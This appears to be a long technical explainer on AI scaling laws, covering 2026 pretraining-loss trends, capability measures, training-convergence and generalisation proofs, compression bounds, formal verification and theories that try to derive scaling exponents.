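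It is a good default. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is not so dramatic when spread over the whole period since GPT-4, at about 0.04 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow once it has used up the backlog. If something more lasting has changed, such as AI systems doing more of the research, the decline should stay steep. We have less than a year of data since the break, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

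Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation that pretraining kept improving while RL got the attention. That is right about 2026, but the same data include flat years before it. Raschka would also like to see the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether a scaling law failed. Under the 2020 compute law, lowering the loss by 16 per cent, from 0.91 to 0.76, takes about 37 times as much compute. That law came from different text and includes no floor on the loss, so the number is only a rough guide, but a fall of this size doesn't require a new law. The flat years also fit the old law if OpenAI's compute for successful pretraining runs barely grew.

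So the series is strong evidence against a permanent wall in pretraining, at least down to a loss of 0.76. It is also decent evidence that pretraining at one leading developer stalled for a while, probably because of how the developer trained its models.

### The same loss with different ability

On 4 December Anthropic replied with its own curve, which also falls over time. The article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is by Jared Kaplan, the first-named author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't depend on the RL that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's worries about a limit based on loss. Developers would have an incentive to get more out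 of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

Lorica illustrates what loss doesn't measure with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. The scores appear to be from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Ivanov quotes a frontier trend of 16.6 points a year on that index, so the 22-point gap is more than a year of progress at that rate.

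Much of that gain came from using RL to teach models to reason, a new method that OpenAI then scaled. When it released o3, OpenAI wrote that it had used about ten times more compute in RL training, and also in reasoning at the time of use, and that performance had risen with compute as it had in pretraining.

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve at a fixed loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over a similar period, so about 52 per cent of their progress did not need a lower loss (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). The release date stands in for everything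 other than loss, including any training aimed at the benchmarks, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply during 2026, but their capability scores didn't rise any faster than before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note with a tentative explanation. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, and the loss doesn't measure this. If, for example, models improved quickly at long reasoning while their loss was flat, and more slowly when it fell, their overall scores could have risen steadily throughout.

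Another possible cause of such bends is the timing of RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's change may be the delayed arrival of large-scale reasoning RL. METR, however, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the change, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). nostalgebraist's account is simpler because it explains both bends with one cause, but it rests on a few noisy data points.

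The gains from RL have also been uneven. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. It also warns that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more compute at the time of use all arrived within a few months, which makes it hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

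### How a whole field could be stuck

Even if scaling still works, the field could be at a poor local optimum, where a much better approach exists but nobody is likely to find it.

One reason is the hardware lottery that Hooker described. Today's chips are built to multiply large matrices, which puts capsule networks, an image-recognition design that relies on other operations, at a disadvantage. Companies buy chips to run transformers, so chip designers optimise the next generation for transformers, and programmers write fast software for the operations that transformers use. A new architecture has to compete using untuned code on hardware built for transformers, often on benchmarks chosen because existing models get interesting results on them.

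Small experiments can also mislead, because some ideas help only at large scale, and most researchers can't afford large experiments. If method A has a loss of 4·C^(−0.05) and method B has a loss of 5·C^(−0.07), where C is compute, then B has the lower loss only when C exceeds about 70,000.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| 70,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
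| 10,000,000 | 1.79 | 1.62 |

B looks worse in every trial below 70,000 units, but at ten million units it reaches A's loss with about a quarter of the compute. Someone who tries B at one size would drop it, while testing several sizes would show that its loss falls faster. Even then, the comparison is hard when the slopes are close, because curves that Lourie and colleagues fitted to small models often diverged badly outside the measured range.

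In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and published results on other innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage is far larger at the frontier than in a small model. With this included, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold.

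This makes it plausible that small trials undervalue some current ideas as well. But researchers did find the transformer, because it was already good at translation in 2017 at the model sizes they could then afford. Small trials lead researchers to overlook only ideas that perform worse at small sizes, and nobody knows which ideas have been overlooked this way.

Patel and Han recognise that their comparison of data and recipes has the same limitation. They measured a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes in small models, but think the main value of such research was to make larger amounts of compute usable by keeping gradients stable and limiting memory use. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations would mostly fail to measure that benefit. It may also exaggerate the value of clean data, since a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text.

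### LeCun, Sutskever and the bitter lesson

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has long argued that large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. His best-known argument is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, that chance is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000. He also holds that text contains too little information about the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that plan using a learned model of the world. They would learn this model by predicting abstract summaries of what happens next, instead of every pixel or word.

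Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a milder criticism. In a talk in December 2024, he predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, to be followed by a return to an age of research, this time with big computers. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and who will probably have a less impressive career than one who did well after 100. He later clarified that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. His claim is about a dead end rather than a stall, so it is compatible with every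 curve in OpenAI's series.

The usual reply draws on two essays. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that once researchers have an architecture that scales, larger networks trained on enough varied data will develop more sophisticated abilities, because those abilities are the easiest way to keep lowering the loss. Easy patterns such as spelling and grammar account for most of the early gains, and the last small reductions have to come from harder things such as consistency and reasoning. If so, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 can matter much more than its size suggests.

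*The Bitter Lesson* does not clearly support one side, however, because it favours methods that scale, and next-token prediction is only one of those. Sutton told the same interviewer in September 2025 that language models are a poor example of the lesson because they imitate human text instead of learning from experience.

### What the results of 2026 settle

LeCun's argument about compounding errors has held up poorly. Huxiu reports that mathematicians at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A system that made an unrecoverable error once every thousand tokens could not have produced that proof unaided. The arithmetic of compounding errors is correct, but it applies only when mistakes go uncaught, and here a checker caught them. Reasoning models also correct their own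 mistakes. A defender of LeCun could fairly reply that a language model with a proof checker is no longer just a language model.

Such results are also hard to dismiss as brute force. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had put to a model, which fully solved 63 per cent of the 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute on average, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That is far less than OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, when about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, according to Live Science.

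Lower pretraining loss probably contributed to the 2026 mathematics results, which Pachocki links to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. It is unknown how much was due to scale and how much to method, because OpenAI has not published an experiment with the same RL on an older base model, or with less RL on the same base model. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is cleaner because the loss hardly changed.

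ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on Sutskever's complaint about generalisation. Players have to work out the rules of small interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model was the same in both setups, so the last 30 points came from the software around it. The rise from under 1 to 70 per cent came from some mixture of better pretraining, more RL and longer reasoning, and again nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

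Anyone who expected models of this kind to fail at unfamiliar problems has to explain that rise. It is weaker evidence against Sutskever's version of the complaint, which concerns how much practice a model needs before it does well, because nobody can tell from a final score how much practice the model had. A fairer test would fix the amount of training on games and puzzles and compare how quickly people and models learn a new one.

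Recent progress also weakens the strongest claims that transformers are a dead end. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI made most of its progress by adding RL on long chains of reasoning, a training method that the early scaling laws did not cover, while its pretraining loss barely moved. This was a larger change than a new learning rate, but it kept the same architecture, pretraining objective and chips. Its success counts against the claim that transformers were at a local optimum in 2023 in Mabrok's sense, in which no modest modification helps much. It leaves open whether a quite different design, given the same money and a decade of tuned hardware, would now be further ahead.

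## What has been proved about training and generalisation

The arguments about stalls and dead ends rest on measurements. Researchers have also proved theorems about neural networks, but most describe networks quite unlike the ones people use. The most useful guarantee is the simplest, and it holds for any model.

### Measuring a finished model

Suppose a developer draws n independent questions from some population and marks a finished model's answers right or wrong. Let δ be the risk of an unlucky sample that the developer will accept. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, with probability at least 1 − δ,

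|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, so the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the rate over the whole population. With only 30 questions, the total in one year's two AIME papers, the margin is 25 points. The model's size and design don't appear in the formula.

The proof assumes that the model does not depend on the test questions. If a developer tests 1,000 models on the same 10,000 questions and keeps the best, the guarantee has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Using δ/1,000 for each model achieves this and increases the margin only to 2.3 points. But the developer has to choose the 1,000 models before testing, because repeatedly adjusting a model after seeing its score can overfit it to the test.

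The guarantee also covers only the population the questions were drawn from. If a model fails on every question of a kind that makes up 1 per cent of that population, those failures add one percentage point to its error. They add 30 points if users ask that kind of question 30 per cent of the time, yet the bound is still correct for the original population. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) likewise defines generalisation as accurate prediction on new data from the same distribution.

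The formula also can't be used for a model that nobody has trained yet, because it is calculated from the model's answers. A developer can use it to put error bars on each point of a scaling curve, but not on the extrapolation beyond the last point.

### Why very wide networks fit their training data

A guarantee about a future run has to cover the training itself. In 2018 several groups proved that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero if the network is wide enough. The proof by Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, is the easiest to follow. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons:

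f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ · ReLU(wᵣ · x)

Each aᵣ is +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The weights wᵣ start as random numbers with a typical size of 1, and training adjusts them to reduce the squared error on n examples.

Du and colleagues followed the network's predictions instead of its weights. Let u be the list of n predictions and y the list of targets. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the predictions change at the rate

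du/dt = H · (y − u)

H is an n × n table. Each entry measures how much correcting the prediction for one example also moves the prediction for another. It equals the dot product of the two inputs, which measures their similarity, multiplied by the share of neurons that are on for both. If H stayed constant and its smallest eigenvalue λ were positive, every part of the error would shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), and the training loss would fall to zero. Du and colleagues proved that in a very wide network λ almost certainly starts out positive, as long as no two inputs are parallel.

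H changes during training because neurons switch on and off as their weights move, but in a wide network hardly any of them switch. In a network of m neurons, moving one neuron's weights by a distance s changes the output by about s/√m, so m neurons moving in helpful directions change it by about s√m. To change the output by 1, each neuron therefore has to move only about 1/√m. With 100 neurons that distance is 0.1, and about 8 per cent of neurons start close enough to their threshold to switch for a given input. With a million neurons the distance is 0.001, and about 0.08 per cent could switch.

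Du and colleagues prove that, with enough neurons, the weights stay close to their starting values and the error shrinks quickly throughout training. Each condition depends on the other, which looks circular, but the proof shows that neither can fail first.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had already worked out the limiting case for deep networks. As the width goes to infinity, the table H, which they named the neural tangent kernel, stops changing during training. The squared error is a non-convex function of the weights but a convex function of the predictions, and with a fixed kernel, training moves the predictions downhill on that convex function.

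Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a convergence result for deep networks of finite width. They showed that near the random starting weights, the gradient is large wherever the loss is large, so that neighbourhood contains no bad minima or saddle points. Training reaches zero loss before leaving the neighbourhood, so it never encounters any bad minima that may exist further away.

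### How wide is wide enough?

These proofs require enormously wide networks. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, compared the requirements and reduced the one for deep networks from about n²⁴ neurons per layer to about n⁸, where n is the number of training examples. For a fixed number of layers and certain kinds of data, *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) reduced it further, to about n³ neurons in one layer and far fewer in the others.

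The table shows how the required width grows with the number of training examples. It leaves out constants, the number of layers and the spacing of the data, so the last column is only a rough indication.

| Proof | Network | Width grows as | With 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer | n¹⁴ | 10⁴² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Many layers | n²⁴ | 10⁷² |
| Zou and Gu | Many layers | n⁸ | 10²⁴ |
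| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | Many layers, one of them wide | n³ | 10⁹ |

Du and colleagues give the required width as n⁶/λ⁴. Zou and Gu converted this to n¹⁴ to allow for λ shrinking as examples get closer together. When the angle between two examples falls from 90 degrees to one degree, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.003, and the required width rises about a billionfold.

Some of the required width is an artefact of the proofs. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are quite large, and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kink in ReLU. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) cites a result by Ji and Telgarsky in which, for one hidden layer and well-separated data, the width needs to grow only as a power of log n. Real image classifiers also work with far smaller networks than the results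 in the table require. Du and colleagues mention Wide ResNet, which has about 100 parameters per training example.

Language models don't meet the assumptions of these proofs. Chinchilla, for example, was not over-parameterised. The proofs also rule out identical inputs with different targets, since no network can fit both. Such inputs are common in text, because many documents open with the same few words and then continue differently.

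### What the network does not learn in these proofs

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the proofs work because of how the model's output is scaled, rather than because of width itself. If a smooth model's output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large number α, weight changes of about 1/α are enough to change the output by 1. The model is almost linear in its weights over such small changes, because curvature contributes only about α × (1/α)² = 1/α, so training amounts to fitting a linear model. They call this lazy training, and very wide networks with the usual scaling are one example of it.

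The drawback of lazy training is that the network does not learn features, the internal patterns that its neurons respond to. In ordinary training, an image classifier develops neurons that respond to edges, textures and eventually objects. In lazy training, the neurons respond to roughly the same things as they did at the random start, and the network learns only how to combine their responses.

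Chizat and colleagues tested whether this matters. They generated data with a network of three neurons and trained a larger network on that data. Ordinary training found the three directions those neurons used. Lazy training also brought the training loss close to zero, but it did not find the directions and did worse on new data. Convolutional image classifiers also got worse as their training became lazier, until they were no better than some classical linear methods.

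Networks reach a low training loss in both regimes, but the 2018 proofs apply to the one that performs worse, which is a serious objection to using them to explain deep learning. Chizat and colleagues also proved that when a model has too few parameters to fit every target, lazy training converges to a local minimum that is generally not the global one. Lazy training therefore doesn't guarantee the best possible fit for a model like Chinchilla, which has too few parameters to fit every target.

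Some theorems go beyond lazy training. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite follow-up work proving that three-layer residual networks can learn some functions more efficiently than any kernel method. Lavie and colleagues still see a substantial gap between theory and practice, because networks often generalise well even when the conditions in the proofs do not hold.

### Why hardness proofs do not predict failure

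Other theorems seem to show that training should be hopeless. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of just three neurons is NP-complete. Each neuron outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and the problem is to decide whether any weights classify every training example correctly. A fast method that always worked could be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method, such as deciding whether there is a delivery route shorter than a given length. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a decade of stronger results of this kind.

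These are worst-case results. Unless all those other problems are easy, every fast training method must fail on some datasets. The proof constructs such datasets by translating a puzzle into training examples so that a perfect set of weights would solve the puzzle, which is not how photographs and web pages are produced.

The theorem also applies only to finding a perfect fit with a network of a fixed size, whereas a developer wants a low loss and can add neurons. The wide-network proofs show that, with enough extra neurons, a perfect fit can be found in polynomial time. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, adding even one or two neurons helped a great deal.

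Gradient descent fails on some very simple data. Suppose the label records whether a secret subset of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. There are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, and any two of the corresponding rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that has the subset almost right therefore does no better than guessing, and the gradient provides almost no information about how to correct it. The problem is not hard in itself, because anyone who suspects that the rule has this form can find the subset with school algebra and a little over 50 examples.

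Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that even hardness results about random data can be too pessimistic. One popular framework considers only algorithms that use noisy averages of the data. It implies that finding a hidden pattern in a four-way table with p entries along each side takes at least about p³ samples, but an efficient method based on eigenvalues needs only about p². When p is 100, the framework's bound is about a million samples, while the eigenvalue method needs about 10,000.

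### The random-label experiment

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a model's score on its own training examples. The classical solution is to prove a bound for every model that training could have produced, just as the developer with 1,000 candidates had to allow for all of them.

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so theorists measure the flexibility of the whole collection of functions those settings produce. E and colleagues describe one such measure, Rademacher complexity. It is calculated by giving each training example a random label of +1 or −1, finding the function in the collection that best matches those labels, and averaging the quality of the match over many random labellings. The gap between training and test performance is at most twice this number, plus a sampling term like Hoeffding's. If the collection can match any labels, the bound allows the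 largest possible gap and is called vacuous.

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard image classifiers as usual. The networks still reached zero training error, which they could do only by memorising the labels.

When labels are assigned at random from ten classes, any network will be wrong on about 90 per cent of new images, so one that fits its training labels perfectly has a gap of about 90 points between training and test error. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has to allow for that gap. The bound is the same when the labels are correct, so it can't explain why the same network then does well on new images.

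Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved that this approach can fail even when it counts only the models that gradient descent actually finds. They constructed problems on which gradient descent learns a rule with very low error on new data. But for almost every training sample, there is a second, equally typical sample that the rule learned from the first gets completely wrong. A bound that covers all these rules together has to allow a gap of nearly 100 per cent, although each rule generalises well. Their examples are special, so the result doesn't show that the approach fails for every network, but it removed much of the hope that a cleverer measure of flexibility would be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still lists such bounds as potentially valid but numerically loose for models that fit their data exactly.

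### Bounds from compression

Another approach is to let the bound depend on the model that training found. Before seeing any data, give every possible model a share of the failure risk δ, with larger shares for models that have shorter descriptions. A model that takes k bits to describe gets a share of about 2^(−k). With m independent training documents, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

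If k is zero, there is only one model, and the bound is the one-sided Hoeffding bound. With 10,000 documents and δ = 0.05, the margin is 19 points for a 1,000-bit model and 59 points for a 10,000-bit model. It reaches 100 points when the model has about 2.9 bits per document, and a language model normally has far more bits per document than that.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) therefore had to compress the model drastically. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, so that a random starting point and a fairly short list of numbers determined all its weights. Because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit, they also mixed a little uniform guessing into the predictions. The table gives their results in bits per token.

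| Model | Loss on held-out text | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GPT-2 small | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 small | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

This was the first proof that a language model does better than guessing on text it has not seen, but the guarantee is very weak. The compressed model provably picks the right next token at least 3.6 per cent of the time, and it often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model is far better, but its bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

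Even so, these bounds can reflect the structure of the training text, which the classical ones can't. When the experimenters shuffled the order of the tokens in each training sequence, the bounds got worse, even though the architecture and the amount of data were the same.

Treating each document as a single data point wastes most of the data, since a document can contain thousands of tokens. But the tokens in a document are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) handles this dependence with martingales, a tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. With so many more data points, much milder compression was enough to obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, including models that write good text.

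Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the method for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their limit on the gap between training loss and expected loss is

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. C is the size of the compressed model per training token, which is about 0.1 at 3 bits per parameter. In a typical case the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. If the training loss is 2, the expected loss is at most 3.8, a perplexity of about 45. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11, a perplexity of 50,000.

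The title's claim about scale needs some care, because the two largest terms in the bound did not shrink as models grew. Finzi and colleagues calculated the bound for the Pythia family of open models, which start at 70 million parameters. The terms for variation in the loss and rounding loss fell with model size, but the two largest depend on bits per parameter and parameters per token, which stayed the same.

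A second argument does make the largest terms shrink. Suppose a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has an identical untrained model. If both copies train on each token as it arrives, the sender can encode the next one using everything the model has learned so far. The message's total length is the area under the training loss curve, and the part of that area above the final loss estimates how much information has gone into the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models held less information per training token. The resulting bounds were looser than the others at Pythia's sizes, but should become tighter than them at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

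That conclusion assumes that the loss keeps following the Chinchilla formula, so using the theorem as evidence for the scaling law would be circular. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why the training curve has its shape.

The bounds also cover only a fresh next token drawn after passages that were in the training data, not new passages. They apply to a rounded and smoothed version of the model. Nobody can calculate them until training has finished, and by then a held-out test is much more precise. The bounds are useful mainly as a partial explanation of why such large models don't just memorise.

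### Proving how a network behaves

Every guarantee so far is about average performance, and a model that performs very well on average can still do something disastrous on a rare input. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in some set.

A network with two neurons computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), and we want to prove that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. The quick method tracks the range of each neuron. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1, which doesn't rule out negative values. The exact method splits the problem by whether the second neuron is on. It is off when x is at most 0.5, so y = x, and on when x is above 0.5, so y = 0.5. In both cases y is at least 0.

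Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, but still verified properties of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Like training, verification is often easier than its worst case. Later verifiers track the range of values each neuron can take and split only selected neurons into cases. They have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, though large language models have at least a thousand times more. These verifiers typically prove that no sufficiently small change to one particular picture alters its label.

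Specifying what to prove may be a bigger difficulty than size, because "the answer is honest" is much harder to write down as mathematics than "the label stays the same". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that needs a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

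Critics replied that such a proof is only as reliable as its world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that the threats people worry about most involve systems far too complicated to model well enough. For example, a proof that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone would need a model of human biology that nobody has. Supporters can answer that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that many useful systems work in narrow settings that engineers already model well. That answer seems right for a power station controller, but much less so for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

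Writing the proofs is another obstacle, and AI can help. Language models can write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software, for example that a program can't crash with a memory error.

Such proofs apply to the software, not to the model that wrote them. Software can be verified because a programming language gives every instruction an exact meaning, programmers divide their code into parts that someone can check separately, and "no memory error" has a precise definition. A network's weights also have an exact meaning as arithmetic, but no one designed them in parts with separate purposes, and no one has a formal definition of the behaviour they should produce. Engineers could verify the software that runs a language model, but this would prove only that it carries out the model's matrix multiplications correctly.

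However, people can trust the model's proofs without trusting the model, because the checker would reject a false proof whoever wrote it. For tasks with a precise specification, a developer can therefore get a guarantee about a model's output without a guarantee about the model itself.

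## Theories that try to derive scaling laws

The guarantees for trained networks don't explain why loss falls as a power law, and the bound that should tighten with scale has to assume the Chinchilla formula. A theory of scaling laws would explain the value of the exponent, which a fit can only estimate. It would also give the range in which the law should hold and help predict where it breaks, which fits alone often can't do. For example, the two formulas compared earlier, one with a floor and one without, nearly coincide at first and then diverge. Knowing the exponent from theory would let us choose between them.

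### Counting the missing skills

The simplest derivation treats a model as a collection of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently needed skills first. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill follows a power law:

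p_k = k^(−(1+a)) / ζ(1+a)

Here ζ(1+a) is the sum of k^(−(1+a)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that lacking it always costs the same extra loss. The reducible loss of a model with the first n skills is then proportional to the share of predictions that need one of the others:

Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ (1/ζ(1+a)) ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(1+a)) dk = n^(−a) / (a·ζ(1+a))

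With a = 0.5, a model with 100 skills lacks the skill it needs for 7.7 per cent of predictions, and a model with 200 skills for 5.4 per cent. Doubling n multiplies this share by 2^(−0.5), so about 71 per cent of the reducible loss remains, whatever the starting value of n.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the reducible loss falls with model size as N^(−a). It falls more slowly with data, because rare skills need more text. If learning a skill takes τ examples of it, the rarest skill a model can learn from D examples, skill n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. So n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.5, the loss falls as D^(−1/3), so doubling the data leaves 79 per cent of the reducible loss.

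The theory therefore implies a smaller exponent for data than for size. Given the published Chinchilla size exponent of 0.34, it implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. But the refit raised the data exponent to 0.37, whereas the theory implies 0.26. Kaplan and colleagues had also found a larger exponent for data (0.095) than for size (0.076).

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, use the same sum over missing patterns but let the number of patterns a model can hold grow as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and reflects how well the architecture uses its parameters. The size exponent becomes γa, and the theory then matches the refitted Chinchilla exponents with a = 0.58 and γ = 0.60. However, it no longer predicts one exponent from the other, because γ can be adjusted to make them fit. They also prove that the number of times a model must see a pattern affects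 the coefficient of the data law but not its exponent.

Scaling can work this way, at least on a task designed for it. Michaud and colleagues created 500 subtasks and gave them power-law frequencies with a = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This would explain how some abilities can appear suddenly in language models whose loss curves have no jumps.

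The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models, after leaving out the largest, which was off the trend. The theory then predicts that skill frequencies fall with rank k as k^(−1.083). To estimate these frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well, grouped tokens with similar gradients, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, give or take at least 0.2. Barkeshli and colleagues later showed that including a floor in the Pythia fit nearly doubles its exponent, which would move the prediction to roughly 1.16. Both predictions lie within the error, so this test provides little evidence for or against the theory.

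Loss on most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, so under their theory most predictions would have to depend on many skills. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

### The dimension of the data

*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) gives another explanation, based on geometry. It assumes that real data vary in only d independent ways, far fewer than the number of values needed to record an example. A photograph has thousands of pixels, for instance, but most combinations of pixel values look like static.

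If a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N cells and fits a flat surface in each, the cells are about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of a flat fit to a smooth function grows as the square of the cell width, so the squared error grows as the fourth power of the width, and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent 4/d is 0.5 when d = 8 and 0.1 when d = 40. Sharma and Kaplan tested this by measuring the dimension and the exponent separately. Their cleanest test used networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could vary d.

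In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data and tested it on a range of standard networks and datasets. They also identified a regime in which dimension doesn't matter. If the dataset stays fixed while the network becomes very wide, the excess loss comes mostly from random variation that averages out, so it falls as 1/width.

The dimension that the theory needs is hard to determine for language. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies d ≈ 53, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 implies 11 or 12. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the theory applies to text at all, because sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious smooth space to divide. The theory might still apply to the continuous vectors that a network turns tokens into, but researchers can measure their dimension only after training the network, which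 makes the theory less useful for forecasting.

### Features that share the same space

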